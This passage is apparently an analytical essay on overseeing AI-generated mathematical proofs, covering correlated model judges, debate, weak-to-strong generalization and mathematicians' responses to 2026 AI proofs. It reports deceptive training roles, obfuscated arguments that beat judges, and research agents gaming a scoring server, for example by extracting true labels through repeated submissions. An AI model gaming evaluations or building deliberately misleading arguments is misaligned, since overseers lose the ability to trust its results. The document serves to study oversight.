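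Model judges are far from independent. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the study behind the figure that Gupta and Joshi cite, gave 1,000 questions to nine models from seven families. Each question asked whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the truth. Kohli calculated the correlation φ between the errors of each pair of models and put the average into a formula from survey statistics:

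effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

With k = 9 and φ = 0.391, the result is 2.18. Adding more judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/φ, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 questions, compared with an expected number below one if they were independent. When they were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected for independent judges.

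Some of those questions are ambiguous, so a model that differs from the majority of 100 people isn't always wrong. But Kohli got almost the same figure, 1.99 effective votes, on another task, where the models chose the better of two answers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

To estimate how such a correlation affects the 500-step proof, we can assume that every checker misses certain kinds of false step and that the checkers make independent mistakes on the rest. If each checker still detects 70% of all false steps and the correlation between two checkers' misses is 0.391, then 14% of false steps are missed by every checker, and each checker misses 18% of the others.

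| Checkers | Chance that all miss the false step, if independent | Chance that all miss it, if correlated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 17% |
| 3 | 3% | 15% |
| 9 | 0.002% | 14% |
| 64 | practically zero | 14% |

Almost all the benefit comes from the second and third checkers. The 14% is only an illustration, because real correlations may not take this exact form and Kohli didn't measure them on proofs. The pattern probably applies to systems that read a proof 64 times with one model, because repeated readings can average out careless mistakes but can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

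Choosing the best models doesn't solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth 1.4 independent votes. Using models from different companies helped little. In a wider set of six frontier models, errors were about as correlated across companies as among three Gemini models.

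Weaker models made different mistakes from frontier models. The correlation between a frontier model's errors and those of a small open model was only 0.07, and adding five small models to the six frontier ones raised the number of effective votes from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three best models (91.5% against 93.3%), presumably because the small models are often wrong. The small models might be more useful for finding a false step, where one justified objection is enough. Moshkov and colleagues saw something similar with versions of a single model. One version accepted eight incorrect proofs, and another, trained differently, rejected six of them.

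More checkers also raise more false alarms. If a checker wrongly objects to only one correct step in a thousand, it will object to something in 39% of flawless 500-step proofs, and at least one of nine independent checkers will object in 99% of them. The objections therefore need checking too, which DeepSeek's meta-verifier does. Checking an objection is easier than finding a fault, because the objection shows where to look.

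### Help for the human judge

People can also use a model's objections to check work. In 2024 McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to comment on code, partly by having people insert bugs and rewarding the model for finding them. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63% of the time. The model also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it made such false reports less often than the model did alone.

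A *prover–verifier game* trains a model to write arguments that suit its checker. In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues, also at OpenAI, trained a small verifier and a larger model on school mathematics. In its helpful role, the larger model was rewarded for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and in its deceptive role, for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepted. The verifier then trained on both. Over the rounds, people with little time became better at judging the helpful solutions and worse at judging the deceptive ones. The game can make honest arguments easier to follow, but it also produces a model that is good at writing misleading ones.

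In *debate*, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2018, two models compete in front of the judge:

1. They give different answers to a question.
2. One supports its answer with a few claims that would together establish it, and the other picks the claim it disputes.
3. The first model supports that claim with smaller claims, and its opponent picks again.
4. When the disputed claim is small enough to check directly, the judge rules on it, and the winner gets the reward.

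Suppose the models disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. One states what the calculation should look like halfway through. If its final result is wrong, either this halfway state is wrong or a mistake comes after it, and its opponent chooses which half to examine. Each round halves the disputed stretch, so after 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check. A debater defending a false result has to defend a false claim in every round, while its opponent only has to keep choosing the half with the mistake.

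Complexity theory makes this promise precise. A judge limited to quick calculations can decide questions that are quick to solve without any help. With one untrusted adviser who supplies solutions, the judge can also decide questions whose solutions are quick to check, the class NP. With two opposed debaters, the judge can decide questions in PSPACE, which a computer can answer with a moderate amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. Mathematicians believe PSPACE is much larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

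The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly, that the judge never errs on the last small claim, and that the claims are precise enough that neither debater can change their meaning partway through. Perfect play could take an astronomical amount of computing. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen, 2024) discusses a later theory, doubly-efficient debate, which removes part of this difficulty. In it, an honest debater can win with a moderate amount of computing even if its opponent has vastly more, as long as the honest debater could carry out the steps of the argument itself.

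Experiments have so far tested something simpler than the full procedure. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024), two models argued about a story that the judges could not read, using quotations that a program had verified. Human judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without debate, and model judges 76%, compared with 48%. The judges could have understood the story if they had been given it, so debate helped by bringing them the relevant passages. When Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried tasks without hidden text the same year, including mathematics and science questions, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the model judge answer alone. An expert facing a proof that nobody can understand is closer to this second situation.

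### Arguments with a fault nobody can find

The most serious objection to debate came from people trying to make it work. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people in front of human judges. According to the summary in *Debate Update*, BlueDot Narrated's audio version of the post, they fixed several problems with the rules but found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. They had no fix for these *obfuscated arguments*.

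Suppose one debater presents a 500-step argument for a false conclusion, and neither debater knows which step is wrong. The honest debater has good reason to believe the conclusion is false but must choose one step to attack. If it chooses at random, it has a 1 in 500 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise the judge examines a sound step and rules for the dishonest debater. The honest debater can consistently say that it is 99.8% confident in each step and still rejects the conclusion, but a debater attacking a valid argument could say the same.

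So a judge who accepts every argument in which nobody can find a fault will accept some false conclusions, but one who rejects all such arguments will also reject long arguments that are sound. This problem didn't arise in the million-step calculation because the honest debater could run the calculation and find the mistake. According to AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, the dishonest strategy takes little computation, but answering it can require solving an intractable problem.

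The objection applies beyond debate. Shao and colleagues assume that a proof is more likely to be valid if a great deal of checking finds no fault in it. That is sound when extra checking tends to reveal faults, but it doesn't tend to reveal the faults in an obfuscated argument. A policy rewarded whenever checkers find nothing wrong could drift towards such arguments without anyone intending it.

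In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), the prover still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but its opponent, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true instead of having to find the false one. The prover then challenges one probability as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. An estimator that can't find the false claim can spread its doubt over all of them, and the prover gains nothing unless it can show that a particular estimate is wrong.

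The paper proves that an honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover while using about as much computation, even when the argument is obfuscated. It also proves that an honest prover can always win if it has a *stable* way of breaking up the claim, meaning that the conclusion doesn't change when the estimates shift slightly.

One example of an unstable argument is a chain of 500 steps that must all hold. If the estimator gives every step a probability of 1, the conclusion also has a probability of 1. If it lowers each step to 0.998 and treats the steps as independent, the conclusion's probability falls to 0.998^500, or about 37%. Avoiding this would require much finer estimates, which may take more computing power than the estimator has. The paper's example of a stable argument is a change to a program with good test coverage. Any single test may be weak evidence that the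 code is right, but enough tests together make it likely, and slightly lowering the estimator's confidence in each one has little effect on the conclusion.

The procedure rejects a claim when no stable argument for it is available. It therefore handles obfuscation by rejecting more true claims, much as the unanimous panel did at the Olympiad. How much this matters depends on how many important truths have a stable argument. The prover needs only one for each claim, but nobody knows whether deep mathematical or scientific claims usually have one, or whether a model in training would find it. The guarantees also apply to the best strategies available to each side, which training may not reach.

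### Judgements that do not split

Everything so far assumes that the whole is right if the parts are, which is true of a proof or a calculation. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines the use of AI agents to research whether the next generation of AI systems is safe. It contrasts "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, with "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may not. The team, which includes Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent debate, doubts that existing forms of debate can handle one central task, combining pieces of evidence that share assumptions.

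Suppose three experiments each multiply the odds of a hypothesis over its rival by four. If the odds start even and the experiments are independent, together they raise the odds to 64 to 1, or a probability of 98%. If all three depend on the same questionable measurement, they may provide little more evidence than one experiment, leaving the odds near 4 to 1, or 80%. A reviewer could check each report line by line, find no errors, and still miss the mistake of treating the experiments as independent. This mistake is harder to spot when agents with the same training produce hundreds of reports.

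Design is similar. Every function in a program can work correctly while the program as a whole is hard to modify, which is partly why maintainers in METR's study rejected changes that had passed the tests. Importance is even harder to check in steps, because a list of true statements about a theorem doesn't establish whether it was worth proving. The agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues mostly responded to specific objections by adding caveats, although their papers needed different experiments.

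Some of these judgements can be partly split into steps. A developer can ask one model to list the assumptions shared by a set of experiments, another to dispute the list, and a person to rule on the disputed entries. This would probably catch a shared dataset or a reused piece of code. It works less well for an assumption so common in the field, or in the models' training data, that neither model mentions it.

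## The case that human experts remain necessary

Many mathematicians want human experts to keep making the judgements that can't be broken into steps, such as whether a theorem matters. Some go further and say nobody should treat a proof as finished until a human expert understands it, even if a proof assistant has checked every line.

Terence Tao, a mathematician who uses AI tools himself and holds a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, has given the most developed version of this view. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems will soon handle a reasonable share of research-level mathematics. His argument concerns what would still be missing if they did, so reports of better models don't refute it.

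### From solving a problem to absorbing the answer

Tao tries to write down what mathematicians want from problem solving, and he has to extend the goal four times:

1. Solve as many open problems as possible. Pursued alone, this produces a flood of wrong solutions. Mathematicians with public email addresses were used to receiving supposed proofs of the Riemann Hypothesis long before AI systems wrote any.
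2. Verify the solutions. A proof can be correct even though nobody understands it. A public database of Erdős's problems holds dozens of AI-generated proofs, and some of the people who submitted them say they aren't qualified to check them.
3. Explain the proofs clearly. Even so, other mathematicians may ignore a clear paper.
4. Have the community accept the results, which means that other mathematicians digest them and use them in their own work.
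5. Absorb them into the standard theory. Over many years, mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, replace its first proof with the right one and teach it to students.

When people did all the solving, these goals tended to advance together. Someone who solved a hard problem had usually invented a technique, could explain it and went on to teach it, so the number of solved problems was a fair measure of progress on the other goals. An AI system can raise that number without advancing the other goals. Tao cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

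He gives two reasons to expect it from AI in particular. Companies profit from achievements they can advertise, and generative models are trained to produce outputs that look satisfactory. The second reason is weaker for a policy trained with Lean, since its proofs have to be valid. But a valid proof can still be unreadable, and Gamburd (2026) points out in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that training on a proof checker's verdict doesn't favour readable proofs.

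Tao also doubts that better prose would be enough. Current models often explain trivial steps at length and the new idea only briefly. A later model might write so smoothly that the easy and hard steps look alike. In a human paper, an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma shows where the author struggled. A developer could presumably train a model to point out the hard steps, so this objection may not last.

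Acceptance is harder to automate because it consists of other people taking up the result. Tao would let journals use AI filters to catch missing citations or incoherent writing, but he doesn't think journals can do without human referees. His rule of thumb is that authors who can't give a clear, expert-level talk on a result shouldn't publish it. By that rule, the Riemann proof was incomplete when Alpöge released it, since he said he had not yet mastered the mathematics around it.

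### Older forms of the argument

In 1979 Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis made a related case against formal proofs about programs. They argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem because colleagues read its proof, criticise it, generalise it and use it, which tends to expose mistakes. A proof that a program meets its specification is usually too long and dull to attract such readers.

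*The Industrialization of Noise* (DeMillo and Lipton, 2026) applies this argument to AI-written mathematics. One of its examples is Euler's formula V − E + F = 2, which relates the numbers of vertices, edges and faces of a solid. It holds for a cube (8 − 12 + 6), but a cube with a cube-shaped cavity inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. Mathematicians needed about a century of counterexamples and debate to work out which solids the theorem covers. The example partly supports the other side, because Lean would have forced Euler to say precisely which solids he meant, although it would not have helped him see which definition was worth having.

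DeMillo and Lipton go too far when they predict that formal provers will always report failure on truly interesting theorems, since Lean had already accepted OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. They make a stronger case about usefulness, arguing that a proof doesn't help solve the next problem if a graduate student can't learn a technique from it.

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, had seen something similar happen without computers. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), he recalls quickly proving a series of theorems about foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers. He wrote them up in a style that outsiders found intimidating, and other mathematicians soon left the field, although many good questions remained. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching people his way of thinking, and others built on it. Thurston judged success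 by "whether what we do enables people to understand and think more clearly".

Machine proofs could lead people to abandon more fields in this way. According to DeMillo and Lipton, Tao warned in October 2026 that undigested machine solutions discourage people from looking for more illuminating ways to reach the same answer.

### The declarations of 2026

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, published on 2 June 2026, warns that AI models produce plausible but unreliable arguments that are hard to tell from correct proofs, which puts reviewers under growing pressure. It also objects to missing citations and raises the concern that companies will steer research towards questions that suit their tools. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, which 16 people spent eight months drafting, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians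 have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*. Peter Scholze welcomed it, and Leiden University (2026) quotes him as saying that the goal of mathematical research is human understanding.

On 11 September, three days after OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement, twenty-five Fields medallists published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, criticising "misaligned goals" between AI companies and mathematicians. According to the Hindustan Times, they warned that the AI industry's rush to solve problems threatened to undermine the purpose of mathematics.

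OpenAI then approached several researchers about an external advisory board. They instead set up an independent one, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), with nine unpaid members. One of them is Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist at EPFL and Imperial College London. Hairer (2026) says in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that the group was prompted by OpenAI's response to the medallists' statement but is free to say what it likes in public.

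AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies from mathematicians. If a mathematician fully understands a result, AGMAI recommends the usual preprint, journal submission and talks. If nobody does, the company should search the literature for earlier versions of the ideas, have a model rewrite the proof in conventional style, formalise it as far as possible, and disclose the prompts, the cost and the number of comparable problems on which its models failed. It should also help pay for efforts to understand the proof, with existing non-profit institutions deciding who gets the money. AGMAI also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. OpenAI declined, saying it needed to keep evaluating its internal models.

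### What expert referees found in First Proof

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, measures how unreliable AI proofs are by testing AI systems on batches of ten research problems. The contributors have solved these problems but never posted the solutions online.

The first batch, in February 2026, had no formal grading. OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems and published its attempts on 14 February. Six days later, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said that at least five were probably correct. OpenAI had also believed its proof for problem 2 was likely to be right, but changed its mind because of the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. People at OpenAI had suggested strategies to the model and chosen the best of several attempts at some problems, so this was not a clean test of the model alone.

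The organisers controlled the second batch more tightly:

1. Four AI systems attempted the ten problems, using models that were publicly available on 28 May 2026.
2. Expert referees judged the solutions for both correctness and quality of exposition. Thirty mathematicians met at Harvard in June to do the grading.
3. A solution passed if the referees found it essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

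Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. Johnson (2026), in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, reports that a few solutions were flawless and that one impressed the referees with a strategy different from the human one, but that others failed.

If each system submitted one solution per problem, between 7 and 28 of the 40 solutions passed (18% to 70%), and referees had to find out which ones. Hairer told Johnson that convincing yourself an AI proof is right takes "quite a lot of effort", partly because the models don't write as mathematicians do. Newer models probably pass more often, but the contributors already knew a solution to each problem, which gave the referees an advantage they would lack on an open problem.

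### What mathematicians learned from the Navier–Stokes paper

Few mathematicians doubt OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, but they learned little from it in the weeks after its release. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) quotes James Maynard as saying it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the 166 pages. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, said the paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine. He thought it could help the field after "some serious re-writing".

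Buckmaster, who was working on the same problem and is not a neutral judge, called it "a terribly written paper". He conceded that his own rushed paper with Alpöge was not very well written either, but he could explain it. Gamburd recounts that Buckmaster explained its main ideas to Tao in a half-hour phone call.

All this was in September, and mathematicians were still complaining of almost impenetrable papers at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October, according to the Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. By then, a team at Cambridge had found that the Lean code and the written proof don't match, which added to the difficulty.

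### Three ways to release a result

Three other OpenAI results from 2026 reached mathematicians in very different ways.

The first concerns how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when n points are placed in a plane, a question Erdős posed in 1946. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, roughly as n^(1 + c/log log n) for some constant c. In May, OpenAI announced that a general-purpose model had disproved the conjecture. According to the website Tech Jacks Solutions, mathematicians from several institutions reviewed the proof, and nine of them wrote a companion paper. One reviewer was Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester, who had documented the errors in an earlier round of AI claims in October 2025.

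Noga Alon of Princeton called the disproof a "spectacular solution", and MIRI's *The Erdős Proof and AI Capabilities* quotes a verdict of "acceptance without any hesitation". The wider problem remains open because the exact growth rate is still unknown. The Erdős counterexample that Alexeev formalised in June is probably this one, in which case Lean has checked it too.

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, in 372 groups of results, after giving its model about 4,000 problems. Lean had checked 162 of them, leaving 560 without such a check. Companion papers for all 372 groups, with nine outside authors each, would have needed more than 3,300 authors, or a few people who each worked on hundreds of papers.

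Some of the results OpenAI released may be extremely valuable. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that a human who had proved the one related to the Riemann Hypothesis would have won "an instant Fields Medal". But DeMillo and Lipton say that OpenAI soon withdrew or revised several manuscripts because of errors, and that hand-picked referees are now reportedly screening some of them. *Mathematicians did not ask for this*, in The Indian Express, reports that the Association for Human Mathematics rejected the whole release. That was predictable, because the association's members pledge not to work with commercial AI companies.

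OpenAI's third result concerned Yang–Mills theory, the set of equations that physicists use to describe three of the four known forces. A Millennium Prize problem requires a proof that the theory exists as rigorous mathematics and a proof that it predicts no massless particles. On 26 October OpenAI claimed to have proved the first part. This time it went to the opposite extreme, giving its 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross, which kept the proof private while checking it.

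The committee mainly checked whether the definitions and the formal theorem matched the standard problem. On 10 November, it said it was satisfied and released the Lean code, about a million lines. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the members as saying that they "do not claim to fully understand" the written proof. After criticism of the secrecy, including AGMAI's call for immediate release, the committee published everything else on 25 November, marked as unassessed.

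Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) report in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* that OpenAI's formal theorem was at first "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. A construction can meet the general requirements for a quantum field theory and still be a trivial theory whose particles never interact. The committee wrote stronger tests, which the proof passed. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction.

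Other experts dispute the committee's conclusion. Woit (2026) argues in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only "weak existence". Such a proof shows that a sequence of approximations has some limit, but establishes little about the limit's properties. The official problem statement excludes such proofs unless other techniques establish those properties. Arthur Jaffe, who co-wrote that statement, sits on the committee. Running Lean again can't settle this disagreement, because it concerns whether the theorem answers the question.

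| Result | Who checked it before release | What was public at the announcement | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distances (May) | Mathematicians from several institutions | The proof | Disproof well received; exact growth rate unknown |
| 722 manuscripts (October) | Lean, for 162 of them | All the manuscripts | Several reportedly withdrawn or revised; most not formally checked |
| Yang–Mills (October) | Five physicists, and Lean | The claim only | All material public; committee accepts the existence proof, Woit disputes it |

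The unit-distance release worked best, but it involved one proof that specialists could read. The Yang–Mills case is good evidence that formal proofs still need expert judges. It is weaker evidence that someone must read the whole proof, because the committee found that the theorem was weak by examining its statement, without mastering the 1,147 pages. In *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, Woit (2026) complains that secrecy kept outsiders from challenging OpenAI's claims for a month. Douglas and colleagues still favour a short, fixed delay before release, but they now say the physics community should set the policy.

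### Truth without understanding

The obvious reply to Tao and Thurston is that a theorem is true whether or not anyone understands its proof. In 1901 Helge von Koch showed that, if the Riemann Hypothesis holds, the number of primes below x differs from a standard estimate by at most a constant times √x·log x. A correct proof of the hypothesis would make that bound a theorem, and mathematicians could use the bound without reading any of the 17 million lines of Lean.

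DeMillo and Lipton answer that results of the form "if the hypothesis holds, then ..." were already good mathematics, and that knowing the hypothesis is true adds little. This understates the value of knowing. Someone who needs the bound for a particular calculation can now rely on it, and mathematicians no longer need to look for a zero off the critical line.

Human understanding is also an imperfect guide to truth. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the mistake. Lean would have rejected it. But Kempe's argument was readable, and Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken built on its ideas when they proved the theorem in 1976. His proof was wrong but still helped people understand the problem, and mathematicians say roughly the reverse about the Navier–Stokes paper.

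### Whether AI can help the readers

A second reply is that AI can write the explanations too. AGMAI accepts part of this, since it says companies should have models rewrite their proofs before anyone else has to read them. Woit notes that other groups began using AI agents to derive written explanations from the Yang–Mills Lean code within hours of its release. If these explanations are good, the shortage of readable proofs could be brief.

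An explanation can be wrong even when the proof behind it is right. AGMAI suggests adding machine-readable links between the written argument and the formal one, so that software could help readers see which Lean lemma supports which paragraph. That could catch a missing step, but a reader would still have to judge whether the explanation conveys the main idea.

Experts can also gain confidence in a proof without reading every line. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (Scardicchio and Sondhi, 2026) tests a difficult human-written proof about chains of quantum particles by carrying out its central construction numerically, on chains of up to 32 particles. In the cases they could compare, the construction's measured probability of success was a million to ten million times higher than the proof's lower bound. This shows other physicists that the mechanism works, and they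 can repeat the calculation, but it doesn't verify the theorem for every length of chain. Scardicchio and Sondhi suggest using such "human friendly" checks on AI-generated proofs.

Even so, expert attention does not grow as fast as output. Scientific American reports that journal editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet. If every result has to wait for an expert, most correct results may never be accepted, and the delay could do harm when somebody needs the answer. Defenders of expert review mostly accept this limit and want the producers to take on the burden. DeMillo and Lipton challenge AI companies to pick one theorem, submit it to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society and send someone who can answer the audience's questions. Tao would give more credit for explaining and refereeing, and less for finding a solution first.

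### Correctness and purpose

Some of this dispute is about whether the results are right. The reasons for doubt include OpenAI's withdrawn First Proof claim, the failed solutions in the second batch, the 560 manuscripts without a Lean check, and the Leiden Declaration's warning about plausible but wrong arguments. Better formalisation could remove most of these worries, but experts would still have to check whether each formal statement matches the question it is supposed to answer, as the Yang–Mills committee did.

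Maynard and Gómez-Serrano complain instead that they have learned little from the Navier–Stokes proof, which they think is correct. A more reliable verifier would not change that. Tao's rule that an unexplained proof is incomplete is a proposal about what mathematicians should publish and reward. He doesn't claim that a theorem with an unexplained proof might be false, so someone who only wants to know which theorems are true can agree with him on every fact and still reject the rule. Objections about missing credit and corporate control would apply even to a proof that was both correct and easy to read.

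Experts can't read enough proofs to supply a training reward directly. A short run of 1,000 updates with 64 attempts in each would produce 64,000 proofs. First Proof brought together 30 mathematicians to grade about 40 solutions, and grading 64,000 that way would take 1,600 such meetings. Experts can decide whether to accept a few important results, but a developer who wants their judgement in the reward has to train a model to grade proofs from a small number of expert verdicts, which brings back the risk of reward hacking.

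## The case that a model can learn past its supervisors

A grader trained on a few thousand expert verdicts may become more accurate than the experts, even though some of those verdicts are wrong. A capable model trained on a great deal of mathematics may already be able to tell valid proofs from invalid ones before it is trained on any verdicts. The verdicts then only need to teach it to report validity, and verdicts that are right most of the time could be enough for that.

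Suppose experts judge 1,000 proofs, half of them valid, and get 600 right. Validity then matches 600 of their labels. An unrelated property, such as having an even number of lines, would match about 500 and would almost never match 600 by chance. Labels with a 40% error rate can therefore still distinguish validity from unrelated properties. If the model learns to report validity as it understands it, its verdicts could be more accurate than the labels it was trained on. Researchers use the term *weak-to-strong generalisation* for cases where a stronger model outperforms the weaker supervisor whose labels trained it. If this worked reliably, developers could keep using expert-level labels after their models had surpassed the experts.

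However, the property "is what the experts would say" matches all 1,000 labels. If a model can work out the experts' opinions as easily as it can work out validity, its training favors reporting the opinions.

### A small model as the teacher

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found a way to study this before models had overtaken their experts. Working at OpenAI, they used a small model in place of the human supervisor:

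1. They trained the small model on true labels and had it label new examples. This was the weak supervisor.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to find out how well it could do.
4. They tested all three on further examples with true labels.

They summarised the outcome as the *performance gap recovered* (PGR):

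PGR = (student − supervisor) / (fully supervised model − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the fully supervised model 80%, the PGR is 15/20, or 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as true ones. The PGR is negative if the student does worse than its supervisor.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. Students did worst at predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people preferred, the task closest to supplying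 a training reward. PGR there was usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2.

Burns and colleagues improved the language results with a *confidence loss*, which trains the student towards a mixture of the supervisor's label and the student's own current prediction, rounded to yes or no. For the largest students, the weight on the student's prediction eventually reached 0.75. If the supervisor gives an answer a 10% chance of being correct and the student classifies it as correct, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.775, so the student mostly keeps its prediction. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It didn't help on every task, and they presented it as a proof of concept.

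They measured only the students' accuracy and did not use any student's verdicts to train a policy. A student with a high PGR can still be a poor verifier. If the student in the 75% example is equally accurate on correct and incorrect outputs, its TPR is 0.75 and its FPR is 0.25. When one attempt in a hundred is correct, only 2.9% of the outputs the student accepts are correct, compared with 1.5% for its supervisor and 3.9% for the fully supervised model.

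### Which mistakes a student copies

Whether a student corrects its supervisor's mistakes depends largely on whether it can predict them. Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that used a language model's internal features. They prepared two sets of labels with the same accuracy. One set came from a classifier that used some of the student's own features, so the student could reproduce its mistakes exactly and ended up hardly more accurate than its supervisor. They made the other set by flipping labels at random, and the student became much more accurate than those labels.

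Random mistakes in a supervisor's labels tend to cancel out. If a student treats 101 questions as alike and each label is independently right 60% of the time, the majority of the labels will be right about 98% of the time. But if the supervisor gets every question of that kind wrong, extra labels only reinforce the mistake. Whether a mistake counts as random depends on what the student can represent. For example, when an expert grades proofs, a student that sees only the proofs can't predict the mistakes the expert makes when tired, but it can learn the mistakes that come from distrusting unfamiliar notation, because the notation is on the page.

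Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work this out exactly for a simple kind of student, one that fits the closest function it can represent to the labels. The supervisor's squared error splits into a part that the student can represent, and therefore inherits, and a part that it filters out:

student's error = inherited part + the error it would make even with true labels

In one of their examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 whether or not the student can represent the larger part of that error. The student's error is 3 if it can't and 6 if it can. The most accurate supervisor is therefore not always the best one to learn from. Fine-tuning a whole language model doesn't fit the assumptions behind this result, so the result is only a rough guide to that case.

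Training for too long can also undo the benefit. In the OpenAI experiments, students with much weaker supervisors often improved and then got worse before they had seen every example once, because they began to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Stopping at the best moment would have raised PGR on the language tasks by 15 percentage points, but finding that moment requires true labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion mathematically. Its bounds are better when the student doesn't overfit the weak labels and when the supervisor is accurate on new examples and well calibrated, meaning that labels it gives with 70% confidence are right about 70% of the time.

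Larger student models agreed with their supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller ones did, even though they had more capacity to learn those mistakes.

### Anthropic's research agents

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) describes a much higher score on a similar task. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gives the technical details. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The task was to pick the better of two chat answers. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, at a cost of roughly $18,000 for computing and model use.

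Each agent got a different, deliberately vague research direction. The agents designed their own experiments, shared results and code, and submitted predictions to a server that returned a PGR score. When Anthropic gave them no separate directions, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

In one of their methods, which had a PGR of 0.93, the student learned from more than labels. A model that gives answer A an 80% chance of being better than answer B should still do so when B comes first. The method adjusted the student to make its predictions confident and consistent when the order was swapped. It also gave more weight to weak labels that matched a pattern the agents' software had found in the student's internal activations without using true labels.

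The comparison with the human researchers is uneven. The two people tuned published methods and, at eight hours a day, would have worked about 112 hours between them, while the agents could invent new methods. More seriously, the agents could submit any number of predictions. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this in effect turned the test set into a validation set, which researchers use to choose a method rather than to judge the final one.

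The agents also found several ways to raise the score without learning from the supervisor:

- On mathematics questions, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and had the student choose it.
- On coding questions, agents ran the programs to find out whether they worked. They also grouped solutions by the model that had probably written them, since some models were right more often.
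- Some agents tried many random starting points for training, kept the one with the best score and used the resulting model to train the next.
- Agents extracted true labels from the server by changing one prediction at a time and checking which choice gave a higher score.

None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. Running a program is a good way to judge it, but doing so here bypassed the weak supervisor that the experiment was about.

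The researchers then tried two of the agents' methods on data the agents had not used to develop them, adjusting settings but not the methods. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse, because it relied on the student's predictions before training, which were poor on code. The best method's results are good evidence that it relied on more than the quirks of one dataset.

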